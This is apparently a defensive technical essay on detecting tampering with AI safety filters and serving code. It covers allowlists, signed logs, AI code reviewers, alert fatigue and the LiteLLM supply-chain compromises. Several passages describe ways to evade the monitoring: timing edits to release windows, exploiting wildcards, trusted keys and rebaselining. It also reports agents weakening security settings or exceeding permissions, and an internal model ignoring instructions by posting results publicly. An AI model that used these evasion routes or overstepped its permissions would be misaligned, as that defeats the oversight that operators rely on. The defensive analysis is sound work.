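If the operator approved 12 releases in a month but the log contains 13 signatures, somebody signed something without approval. The log is too long for anyone to check this by reading it, since the two files in one release of Sigstore's own signing tool are entries 192,161,199 and 192,161,200.

This works only if servers reject signatures that are not in the log. Otherwise an intruder with a stolen key can sign a file privately and leave no trace. The log also cannot expose a bad change that went through the operator's approval process, because that change has a matching entry. An alarm may also come too late, since a server could load the doctored filter minutes after it is signed. Making servers wait an hour before accepting a new signature would give the operator time to object, but it would slow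 updates.

A public log also reveals when a company signs something and under which identity. An operator that does not want to reveal how often it changes its filters can keep a private log, but an intruder who controls that log could rewrite it. Sending each new root to an outside auditor would make a rewrite detectable without publishing the events.

### When AI agents write or review the change

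All of this assumes that people have time to review changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and that AI agents were responsible for over 80% of that growth. The average size of a change also roughly doubled, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes the same problem more generally and reports that Anthropic launched a set of reviewing agents in November.

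Meta's response is RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. It has handled more than 25,000 changes a day. At five minutes each, reviewing that many would take about 260 people working full time.

RADAR first estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. Changes written by people normally qualify only if they are among the safest 5%, but changes from some automated sources with a good record can qualify if they are among the safest 50%. An AI reviewer then reads the code and approves the change only if it finds no sign of risk and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. RADAR cannot approve some code, including code that needs additional reviews. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes, of which over 331,000 went into Meta's code. These changes had one-third the reversal rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate.

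Those rates should be low, because RADAR selects the safest changes. They also mostly measure accidents. A one-line edit that raises a filter's threshold is small and tidy and breaks nothing, so a score trained on past incidents might well classify it as safe. RADAR's AI reviewer checks for security flaws, but Adams and colleagues do not report a test with deliberate sabotage.

Approval by AI is spreading beyond Meta. An agent now reviews and merges most changes to one of the web company Vercel's largest codebases, according to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. ("PRs", or pull requests, are proposed changes.) InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the PyTorch project has adopted an open version of RADAR. When PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in May, it limited such approvals to changes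 by maintainers who already have approval rights over the files involved. It said this would remove friction for changes that are easy to review without relaxing its standards. Still, a maintainer's change can now go in without a second human seeing it, so an intruder with one maintainer's account only has to get a change past an AI reviewer.

When GitHub's AI agent, Copilot, writes a change at someone's request, that person's approval does not count towards the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that another reviewer must approve the change. This rule sensibly treats the person who made the request as an author. Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let Copilot's approval count. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the option is off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files,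 and any new edit cancels the approval. An operator who turns it on should make sure that Copilot never supplies the second approval for a change it wrote.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement at OpenAI related to using an AI agent as a second reviewer. One agent does the work, and another decides whether it may take actions outside its restricted workspace. The roles are separate because an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval. The reviewer allowed 713 and denied seven, and only three ended with a question to the user.

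In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from malicious instructions hidden in the agent's input, and 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings. Missing about one in ten of these overeager actions is too many if the weakened setting is a safety filter's threshold. More capable models did better in these tests, so newer ones probably miss fewer. But Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they warn that it does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote a bad change, it may share the flaw that caused it.

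Human approval can also fail. Trębacz and colleagues observe that people who face constant requests get tired and approve things they don't understand, or switch the restrictions off. An agent that reads each change carefully is a better check than a person who signs off on 200 changes a day.

Wrongly set permissions can also defeat the approval rule, even when reviewers judge well. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud service had an outage of around 13 hours after engineers used the company's coding agent, Kiro. According to TechRadar's *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers*, Amazon said that human error had given the agent broader access than intended, and that the tool usually needs approval from two people before it acts. An agent's account should be unable to write to the allowlist or access the keys that sign entries, regardless of the agent's instructions about approval.

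It seems reasonable for an AI operator to let agents review every change and approve low-risk changes to serving code, provided the allowlist entry records that an agent approved them. Changes to weights, safety filters, system prompts and the allowlist itself should still need approval from two people. Anthropic announced four changes to Fable 5's safeguards in twelve weeks. Even if it made ten times as many, that would be about one every two days, which two people could read properly.

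## How many false alarms do ordinary updates cause, and what reduces them?

Two people can read every change to a safety filter, but updating thousands of servers changes too many files for anyone to read, so a program has to match those changes to the allowlist. Some legitimate changes will fail to match because somebody forgot an entry or an installation stopped halfway. Each mismatch raises a false alarm, so even a tiny failure rate creates a lot of work on a large system.

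### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. An operator has 2,000 servers and makes three releases a day, each of which changes 40 tracked items on every server. The number of changes a day is

2,000 × 40 × 3 = 240,000

If 99.9% of 240,000 daily checks match an approved entry, the other 240 raise alerts. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 20 hours of work a day.

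If someone tampers with the system once a year and the monitor always raises one alert for it, only one alert in 87,601 (about 0.001%) is real. An analyst could therefore dismiss every alert without looking and be right more than 99.99% of the time.

This monitor never misses tampering and wrongly flags only one legitimate change in a thousand, yet any given alert is almost certainly false. With 87.6 million legitimate changes a year and only one malicious one, it raises about 87,600 false alerts and one real one. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, credits Stefan Axelsson with formalising this "base-rate fallacy" for security alerts and considers it a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

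For half of the alerts to be real, there could be only one false alarm a year, or one mismatch in 87.6 million changes. Matching 99.99% of changes instead of 99.9% would still leave 24 alerts a day.

### Counting each change once

The calculation above counts the same change up to 2,000 times. Each release installs the same 40 items on every server, so three releases make at most 120 distinct changes a day. Suppose the monitor combines alerts with the same item, old hash and new hash. If 99.9% of distinct changes match the allowlist, the operator gets 0.12 false alerts a day, or about 44 a year. One alert in 45 is real, and staff have time to investigate them all.

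How much grouping reduces alerts depends on why changes fail to match the allowlist. A forgotten allowlist entry causes 2,000 identical alerts, which grouping combines into one. But a server whose installation stopped halfway may have a damaged file that no other server has, so its alert stays separate. If half of the 240 daily alerts had causes specific to one server, grouping would reduce the other half to about 22 alerts a year, but 43,800 separate alerts a year would remain.

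Servers that update late are easier to handle. Their old and new hashes match an approved entry and only the time is wrong, so the program can list all of a release's late servers in one alert.

Grouping by exact hash doesn't hide tampering, because an altered file has a different hash. Grouping everything that changed during a release would be riskier, because an intruder's edit could go unnoticed among 40 expected changes.

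### What updates do to a file monitor

Before Kim and Spafford gave Tripwire its update mode, users had to regenerate the whole database to accept any change. The two were later astonished that people had put up with this.

Some of the unannounced changes that Tripwire exposed involved hundreds of programs. The alerts took time to investigate, but they gave administrators a reason to enforce their notification policy, which would reduce such alerts in future.

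In *The Trouble With Tripwire*, Arnold (2001) called the program a "labor time-sink". Checking a dozen machines three times a day could produce over 1,000 reports a month, any of which might contain the one important change. At that rate, 2,000 servers would produce 180,000 a month. After someone installed a large software package, every check repeated the same long report until an administrator updated the database. The obvious way to investigate a changed text file was to compare it with a backup, but this took so long that administrators tended to skip it.

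Operating system updates can cause especially large bursts of changes. In *SLEUTH* (2018), a study of software that reconstructs attacks from server logs, upgrading one Ubuntu server changed 110 packages and several thousand files. Linux Pro Magazine's *Detecting when you need to system rescue* warns that people who get a flurry of alerts at every update will probably switch the monitoring off or start ignoring it.

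Listing the correct hashes before each update would help reduce false alarms, but *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) explains why this is difficult. Packages depend on one another in complicated ways, the final settings can depend on the installation order, and security updates arrive unpredictably. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected updates made healthy machines fail checks by Keylime, an open-source program that checks what software remote machines have loaded.

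No published study appears to have measured how many false alarms updates cause on AI serving systems, or how well the people who monitor those systems cope with them, so the 99.9% in the example is a guess. An operator can measure its own rate by running the monitor for a few weeks without blocking anything and recording the cause of each mismatch.

### How people cope with too many alerts

The nearest evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that review an organisation's security alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied a nine-person team at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Its network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. With the team's help, the researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the last 20 months by cause:

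| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Legitimate activity that matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The centre itself was responsible for much of the legitimate activity. Outside companies it had hired to test its security caused 2.7 million alerts. The most persistent supposed attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a security team member had set up but not documented.

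Three attacks caused all 1,114 of the real alerts, and one of them caused 1,101. Another of the three, in which somebody used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, caused a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. The team still caught it, helped by rules it had added after an earlier mining case. So a busy team can find one real alert among thousands if the rule behind it is specific enough. Excessive alerts were not the team's only problem, because the network monitor failed to detect four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022.

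Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One analyst said that 99% of the team's alarms were false but that "we still have to look at them". Most of the false alarms were triggered by real events with a legitimate explanation, often a change that nobody had told the analysts about. At one centre, neither the analysts nor the networking team could explain a surge of unusual traffic, which came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling them.

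The researchers also describe the theft of customers' card details from the US retailer Target in 2013. Target's new detection software found the intruders' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. We don't know whether false alarms were the reason, though the researchers suspect that staff were sceptical of the new tool.

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 people from security operations centres for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. The interviewees complained about the volume of alerts but did not consider false positives a major issue. The two studies may disagree mainly because people use the term "false positive" differently, as not everyone would apply it to a nuisance alert about a real but harmless event.

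*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether false alarms make people miss real ones, which interviews can't show. It recruited 52 volunteers, many through university courses and mailing lists, and analysed the results of 51. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

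| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms that participants passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms was slower and passed on many more of them, but the share of real alarms it found did not differ significantly from the other group's. This is mildly reassuring, but the sessions lasted only an hour, and neither group's share of false alarms was close to the 99.999% in the worked example. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which people became worse at spotting phishing emails, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. I expect an analyst who sees one real alert a year to do worse than these volunteers.

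### Making legitimate changes predictable

An operator can reduce alerts either by making more legitimate changes match the allowlist or by showing people fewer of the mismatches. The first costs work and the second usually costs some detection, so it makes sense to try the first as far as possible before turning to the second. Applied separately to the original 240 alerts a day, the main remedies have these effects:

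| Remedy | Alerts a day | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Better records, so that 99.99% of changes match | 24 | Staff must record every change beforehand |
| Replacing whole server images | 6 | Small fixes need a new image |
| Tracking 10 items instead of 40 | 60 | Changes to the other 30 go unnoticed |
| Ranking by importance | 240, in a better order | A low-ranked alert may go unread |
| Delaying alerts during releases | Depends on how many mismatches correct themselves | Tampering goes unnoticed for longer |

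Most organisations already keep tickets, which are records of planned work. A program can compare each alert with the open tickets and close those that match a planned change. For this to work, staff must file a ticket before every change, however small. The ticket also has to include the new hash, as a full allowlist entry does. If it says only "filter maintenance, Tuesday morning", the program will close every alert about the filter from that morning, including any caused by an unauthorised change.

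Packages from outside are harder to match because their installation scripts can change settings in unexpected ways. Ozga and colleagues built a service that sits between servers and the public software collection. It rewrites each package so that installation always has the same result, and signs the files so that a monitor can recognise them. The service could handle 99.76% of the packages in the two main collections for Alpine Linux, an operating system, and made the collection 3.6% larger. An operator would have to maintain the service and protect its signing key. *SLEUTH* used a single, simpler rule that treated Ubuntu's standard update tools as trusted updaters because they verify packages before installing them.

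Staff can also choose never to edit a running server. For each release, they instead build one new server image, start new servers from it and shut down the old ones. The monitor then compares one hash per server instead of 40, which reduces the example's totals to 6,000 changes and six alerts a day. The order of installation also stops varying between servers, because staff install everything once, when they build the image. The main benefit is that any edit to a running server is suspicious, because no legitimate process makes one.

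The drawback is that a one-line fix requires a new image and 2,000 restarts. If the image contained a 140 GB model, each release would copy 280 TB of data, so operators should keep the weights outside the image, with their own manifest. Images also don't help with thresholds and feature switches that staff change while a server is running. Shutting down an old server can destroy evidence of tampering, so the monitor should run a final check beforehand.

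### Showing people fewer alerts

Linux Pro Magazine advises monitoring only critical files. Excluding logs and temporary files is reasonable, because they change constantly and don't affect users' answers. Excluding serving code is harder to justify, because an operator can't always predict which file an intruder will choose. Exclusions also tend to stay in place. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) found that maintainers of a large public set of detection rules had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times.

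Arnold preferred to remove repetition. A small program compared each Tripwire report with the previous one and passed on only what was new, with one line for each file. Arnold was also developing a way to replace a long list of changed files with the name of their folder and a count. If a change is reported only once and the person on duty overlooks it, nobody gets a reminder. An operator could prevent this by keeping each alert open until someone records an explanation.

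Summaries can also discard information that investigators need later. The network monitor that Yang and colleagues studied combined many scanning alerts into one and left out the list of targets, so they could identify the target in only 7.5 million of 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the centre could store for only two years. A grouped alert about changed files should therefore include the name of every affected server and the time of each change.

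Ranking keeps every alert but puts the most suspicious first. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight sets of alerts, seven from simulated networks and one from a company's 44 working servers. The company's servers raised 15,060 alerts in a week, including those from a simulated attack. The researchers scored each alert by its severity and by features such as the number of different kinds of alert on the same machine at about the same time.

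The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Ordering by severity alone gave 0.72 on average, and the combined score gave 0.92. If both methods worked equally well in the worked example, an analyst using the combined score would read an average of 19 of the day's 240 false alarms before reaching the real one, or 67 with severity alone.

This kind of ranking might not work as well for file changes. The two best single measures gave high scores to bursts of alerts and to several kinds of alert close together, because attacks in the test data often caused both. But an ordinary release also changes many files at once, while an intruder who raises one threshold causes a single alert. Ranking file changes by the importance of the changed part and by how few servers share the new hash would probably work better. A filter setting that differs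 on one server out of 2,000 would then come first. Rarity did poorly on its own in the study, but there it meant how rarely a type of alert occurred, not how few servers had the same file.

Delaying alerts reduces false alarms because many mismatches disappear by themselves. A server halfway through an update may have new code and old settings, a combination nobody approved, but a few minutes later it has the new settings too. The monitor can wait until the release is complete, check again and report only what still doesn't match.

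If each of three daily releases takes an hour, the monitor holds alerts for three hours a day, or an eighth of the time. Anyone who knows the schedule can tamper at the start of a release and have almost an hour before an alert is sent. If they reverse the change before the second check, there will be no alert unless the monitor logs the result of the first check. The operator can reduce this risk by delaying alerts only for items that the release should change, so that an unexpected change to a safety filter still triggers an alert without delay.

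### Does AI-written code make this worse?

AI companies now use their own models to write most of their software. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

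Neither figure gives the rate of change. Total code output has increased fivefold if Anthropic's staff write as much code as before and this is now only 20% of the total, but it may not have increased at all if Claude has merely replaced their typing. The 51% rise in code changes per developer at Meta is more direct evidence that AI speeds up development, though by much less than one might expect from the hundredfold figure.

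More code changes don't necessarily cause more alerts, because one release can contain any number of changes. If the operator in the example wrote five times as much code and made 15 releases a day instead of three, it would get 1,200 alerts a day at the same match rate. If it kept to three releases and replaced whole images, it would still get six, but each release would contain five times as much new code, so anyone investigating a mismatch would have more to read. Prompts and filter settings are a separate problem, since staff often change them outside releases.

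AI agents might also make more changes without permission. Transformer reports that an internal OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on GitHub. If agents made ten unapproved changes a year to the example's servers, analysts would have to find ten more real alerts among 87,600 false ones.

Automation could improve the match rate. A release system can fill in the hashes itself and reject any change that lacks a complete record, whether a person or an agent wrote it. With five times as many changes, the operator would have to match 99.98% of them instead of 99.9% to stay at 240 alerts a day. That seems achievable if most mismatches come from forgotten entries, but better records won't help much if most come from faulty installations.

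## When does an allowlist become too broad to detect tampering?

Keeping better records takes work, so staff who face hundreds of alerts a day may widen the allowlist instead. An entry that permits any change to the serving code folder immediately stops false alarms about that folder, but it also stops alerts about tampering there.

### The trade-off

Let *A* be the set of changes that the allowlist permits, *L* the legitimate changes in a year and *T* the attempts at tampering. Then

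false-alarm rate = share of *L* outside *A*

miss rate ≥ share of *T* inside *A*

The second line gives only a minimum miss rate, because the monitor may fail to measure the part that changed, or a person may dismiss a real alert. Each new entry makes *A* larger, so the false-alarm rate can only fall or stay the same, while the minimum miss rate can only rise or stay the same.

Take the operator with 2,000 servers, whose three releases a day produce 43,800 distinct changes a year. It could write its allowlist for serving code in three ways. The first permits only exact hashes, the second permits any file in the folder that has a trusted publisher's signature, and the third permits any file in the folder. Every approved file has that signature, so each list includes everything on the one before. These numbers are invented, as are the 100 attempts at tampering:

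| List | Legitimate changes outside *A* | False-alarm rate | Tampering inside *A* | Miss rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | 44 | 0.1% | 2 of 100 | 2% |
| Trusted publisher | 9 | 0.02% | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Whole directory | 1 | 0.002% | 90 of 100 | 90% |

The exact-hash list misses two attempts where somebody got a harmful file approved. The publisher list also misses attempts that use an old signed version or a malicious release from the publisher. The directory list detects only the ten attempts that put files outside the listed directories.

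Allowlisting a trusted publisher instead of exact hashes avoids 35 false alarms a year but misses 13 more of every 100 tampering attempts. With one attempt a year, that is about one more missed attack every eight years. Many operators would probably accept this trade-off.

### Why the average misleads

That calculation assumes that people choose tampering methods at random. An insider who can read the allowlist will choose one of the 15 methods that the publisher list misses, so the miss rate for that insider is 100%. Averages work well for false alarms because nobody designs ordinary updates to trigger them.

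For someone who can choose, the operator needs a different test. Let *R* be the set of harmful changes that a particular person is able to make. The allowlist fails against that person if *A* and *R* have even one change in common. The answer depends on who the person is:

| The tamperer controls | Exact hash | Trusted publisher | Whole directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder, but no signing keys | Alarm | Alarm, unless an old signed version is harmful | No alarm |
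| The publisher's releases | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| The operator's approvals | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

The exact-hash column applies only if staff remove the hashes of faulty old versions and examine each release before adding its hash. If a program verifies an update's signature and then adds its hash without any test or review, it will also add the hash of a signed malicious release. The list is then as broad as the publisher list, even though it contains exact hashes.

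The number of changes an allowlist permits is a poor measure of its safety. An allowlist that lets log files grow permits unlimited states, but all of them are harmless if nothing in the system acts on the logs. An allowlist of only 20 safety filters fails if one of them has a serious gap and a tamperer can reinstall it.

Narrowing an allowlist may achieve little if it still permits even one harmful change that an attacker can make. If the monitor skips five folders of serving code and the operator starts monitoring four of them again, an insider can still tamper with the fifth. Outsiders who don't know what the list permits have to guess, so their chance of going undetected is closer to the average across the changes they could make. Keeping the list secret helps against outsiders, but only until they break into a machine that stores a copy.

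### How lists widen

Some exclusions are easy to justify. IBM's command for verifying Granite models skips .git, which holds the download's version history, and .gitattributes, which holds instructions for the program that manages that history. Sigstore describes ignored paths as a feature for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the publisher won't distribute with it. An operator can check whether a file affects behaviour by recording which files the serving software opens when it loads the model and answers a few requests. If it opens neither .git nor .gitattributes, skipping them is safe. The operator should repeat the check after each upgrade of the serving software, because a new version might read more files.

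A wildcard is a pattern that matches many names, such as "*.sig" for every file whose name ends in ".sig". In December 2025 a GitHub user called ralphbean (2025) proposed that Sigstore's model-signing software should skip such files by default, along with two other kinds that hold signed statements about a model. The exclusion is useful because publishers add these statements throughout a model's life, and each addition would otherwise invalidate the original signature. The proposal also included an option to turn the exclusion off. But a wildcard checks only a file's name, and anyone who can write to the folder can give a file a matching name. The exclusion is harmless only if the serving software never loads or runs a file with one of those names.

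Trusting a signing key permits everything that anyone has signed with it. Sedgewick and colleagues point out that this is a poor rule when a publisher makes several products and the operator wants only some of them. Similarly, if an AI company signs its normal biology filter and a more permissive one for life scientists with the same key, a rule based on that key will accept either filter on any server. Many allowlisting products go further and let administrators name trusted users or network locations, whose files are then added to the list automatically.

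Exceptions accumulate because adding one solves an immediate problem, while nobody notices any benefit from removing it. Hashes of old versions accumulate in the same way. A filter that changed as often as Fable 5's safeguards did after launch would go through about 35 versions in two years. If nobody removes the old hashes, the allowlist will permit a server to load any of the 35, including versions that the operator replaced because they missed something dangerous.

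An allowlist broadens quickly if it approves each part separately. With ten approved versions of each of five parts, a server can run 10<sup>5</sup>, or 100,000, different combinations without raising an alarm, although the operator has probably tested only ten. For example, an operator might remove a refusal instruction from the system prompt because a new filter blocks the same content. The new prompt with the old filter would then lack both protections, even though each part is approved. Approving the signed manifest of each complete release instead permits only the ten tested combinations.

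### Rebaselining errors

Rebaselining can turn an unauthorised change into an approved one. For example, an operator might check its servers at 2 a.m. every day and make a release at 10 a.m., after which a script records the current state of every file as the new baseline. If somebody raises a filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 at 9 a.m., the script stores 0.95 an hour later, and the next check finds nothing wrong.

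Any change made between 2 a.m. and 6 p.m. enters the baseline before a check can find it. Those 16 hours are two thirds of the day, so this operator would miss two thirds of changes made at random times, and all of them if the tamperer knew the schedule. Once the high threshold is in the baseline, the monitor also raises an alarm if an engineer notices the error and restores 0.5.

Three precautions prevent this:

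1. Run a check immediately before each release, while the old baseline is still in force.
2. Take the new hashes from the release's signed manifest, which the build system produced, and never from a live server.
3. Replace only the baseline entries for items that the release was supposed to change.

Sedgewick and colleagues give a similar warning about the first baseline. They recommend scanning a clean computer, one that no user has ever had access to, because scanning any other machine may put malware on the list. By that standard, a server that has been answering public requests for months is a bad source for a baseline.

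### Malicious updates from trusted sources

Many AI systems use LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to models from many providers. Malicious versions reached users through official channels twice in 2026, and both times the malware stole passwords and access keys. There is no sign that it altered models' answers, but it ran on the same machines as the serving code.

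The first case began on 24 March on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. LiteLLM's build system installed whichever version of the security scanner Trivy was newest, without pinning it or checking a hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. A malicious release of Trivy exposed LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and two malicious versions of LiteLLM followed.

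Many users also trusted whichever version was newest. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. The first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package about 70 minutes after that.

The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the malware was discovered after the package crashed inside a code editor. Researcher Callum McMahon found that the two compromised versions had no matching release in LiteLLM's official code repository. LiteLLM's notice, reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), said the malware had not affected customers who ran the official container image, because that image pinned its dependencies. LiteLLM then audited its earlier releases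 and published SHA-256 hashes for the safe ones in a *Security Update* (2026), which users could use as an exact-hash allowlist.

LiteLLM tightened its release process after that. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes short-lived publishing credentials, signed container images and version labels that nobody can move to a different image. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that only an account tied to one laptop in the company's office could publish a release.

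On 21 October the improved pipeline itself "built, signed and published" a malicious version, in LiteLLM's words. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace the attack to two permissions that should not have been in force. The first was a key that staff had accidentally published in May and never revoked, although they had identified that it needed to be. The second was a temporary exception. To release fixes more often, the company had decided earlier that week to let any two engineers start and approve a release without the account in the office. The intruder controlled more than one engineer's account, so the two approvals came from one person.

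The exception was only days old, so an expiry date would not have helped. A narrower exception, such as one tying a second account to a second laptop, might have helped. Jensen and Wang caution that the intruder also had an owner's access and could have removed the rule. They think the intruder used two accounts because changing the rule would have left more obvious traces.

Several security companies identified the LiteLLM malware within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but LiteLLM's staff didn't learn of it until more than an hour later. The package was available for 1 hour and 44 minutes and the container images for 2 hours and 34 minutes, partly because staff had to wake the people who could remove the images. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of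 about 49,000 downloads.

The build record gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the genuine repository is "BerriAI/litellm", according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A rule that required only a valid signature would have accepted the image, but a program could also have checked for the exact source name and rejected it.

In a third case, on 11 May, researchers at Aikido Security found a malicious version of mistralai, the Python package for using the French company Mistral's models. It was one of more than 170 packages in the same campaign. LiteLLM said in a *Security Update* (2026) that its software was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. Removing a dependency also takes it off the allowlist, which is at least as safe as any check on it.

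The two LiteLLM cases show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Rule for accepting a new version | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version under the official name | Accepts | Accepts |
| Valid signature from the release pipeline | Not yet available | Accepts |
| Signature, plus the exact source repository | Not yet available | Rejects |
| Hash that the operator approved after its own review | Rejects, if the review finds the malware | Rejects, if the review finds the malware |
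| Any version at least three days old | Rejects | Rejects |

PyPI recommends the last rule, which it calls a dependency cooldown. Both malicious releases were gone within three hours, so a one-day wait would have been enough. If every user had waited in March, though, the crash that exposed the malware might not have happened until the wait was over. Security companies found the October malware by examining new packages, which they can do while everyone else waits. A cooldown also delays urgent repairs, so PyPI advises users to scan for known vulnerabilities and let security updates through early. An intruder could exploit that exception by describing a malicious release as a security update.

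Recovering from a compromise includes removing entries that should no longer be trusted from the allowlist. LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, but replacing a key does not cancel the signatures already made with it. An operator whose allowlist still includes the old key could accept a saved copy of the malicious image.

Tampering with an operator's own systems will probably last longer than it did in these cases. Thousands of people install LiteLLM, and security companies scan it for malware within minutes, but nobody outside an AI company examines its private safety filter. A malware scanner would also miss a raised filter threshold, because the change contains no malware.

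### Measuring how broad a list is

An operator can calculate several warning signs from the allowlist and the monitor's logs. The readings here are invented:

| Measure | Reading | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 31 of 400 entries have no end date | Give each one an owner and an end date |
| Use | 120 entries have matched nothing for 90 days | Remove them, except those kept for emergencies |
| Distinct states | One publisher entry has let in 212 different hashes | Replace it with exact hashes |
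| Share excluded | The monitor skips 6% of the files that servers open | Justify each exclusion or end it |

Allowlisting software can help with the first three. Sedgewick and colleagues note that most products can also keep an inventory of the versions on each machine, including any that are too old. If an approved version is no longer on any server, its hash can usually come off the list.

The number of hashes an entry has allowed reflects only past matches, so a publisher entry that has matched two files could still match a harmful third. For some entries, the operator can test the worst change they permit. If an entry lets staff set a threshold anywhere from 0.45 to 0.60, the operator can set it to 0.60 on a test server and send the usual dangerous requests. If the filter still blocks enough of them, it will also do so at every lower threshold, because those are at least as strict. The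 operator can't test a trusted key or an excluded folder this way, because nobody can list everything that either one permits.

The share of data that an allowlist excludes from monitoring can be misleading when measured in bytes. If a server holds 140 GB of weights and 2 GB of code and settings, a monitor that ignores all the code and settings skips only 1.4% of the data but misses every kind of tampering except changes to the weights. Counting the files that the server opens while answering requests is a better measure.

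### Planting harmless changes

The direct way to test an alarm is to make an unapproved change and see whether the alarm goes off. Planted changes like this can reveal tampering that the allowlist would miss, while a trial in monitoring mode reveals legitimate changes that it wrongly flags.

A planted change should affect the file's hash but not the answers that users get. Suitable examples are an extra comment in a program, an empty file in the serving-code folder, or last month's filter on a server that receives no public traffic. The last of these also tests whether anyone has removed the old version's approval. A test could run as follows:

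1. One person chooses the change and its time, writes both down, and gives a signed copy to someone outside the monitoring team.
2. That person makes the change without adding anything to the allowlist.
3. The monitoring team responds as it would to any alert, without knowing that this one is a test.
4. The operator records when the monitor raised the alarm and when a person identified the change.
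5. Someone removes the change, and another check confirms that the old state is back.

The signed copy protects against an intruder who tells investigators that the change is only a test. The two times in step 4 distinguish an allowlist that is too broad from a team that is ignoring its alerts.

Random tests give limited evidence. Even if the monitor detects 30 out of 30 randomly placed changes, its true miss rate could be almost 10%, since a monitor that misses 9.5% of such changes has a 5% chance of passing all 30 tests. Tamperers also don't choose where to make changes at random. It is better to aim the tests at the weakest parts of the allowlist, with at least one test for every wildcard, trusted key and excluded folder. If an exclusion is deliberate, the monitor should raise no alert, but the test makes staff reconsider whether they still want the exclusion.

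Planted changes may also keep analysts alert. With grouped alerts, the example operator gets about 44 false alarms and one real alert a year. One planted change a week would add 52, so 53 of the 97 alerts would come from unapproved changes, and analysts would have good reason to investigate each alert. They might start to assume that every odd alert is another test, so the operator should judge them on whether they identify the change, not on whether they guess its purpose.

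### Is a broad list that people heed better than a strict one they ignore?

Operators who widen their lists can reply that a strict list detects nothing if nobody reads its alerts. This is a serious argument, because detection needs both steps to work:

chance of detection = share of tampering outside *A* × chance that someone investigates the alert properly

Return to the three lists, and suppose that alerts from the exact-hash list overwhelm staff so badly that they investigate only one in five properly. They investigate 90% of alerts from the publisher list and all of those from the directory list. The chances of detection, again with invented numbers, are:

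- exact hash: 0.98 × 0.2 = 20%
- trusted publisher: 0.85 × 0.9 = 77%
- whole directory: 0.10 × 1 = 10%

On average, the publisher list is much better than the strict list that has been neglected. Sedgewick and colleagues likewise treat the choice of what to match as a balance between security, maintenance and ease of use. They also warn that some users will bypass a control if doing so is easy.

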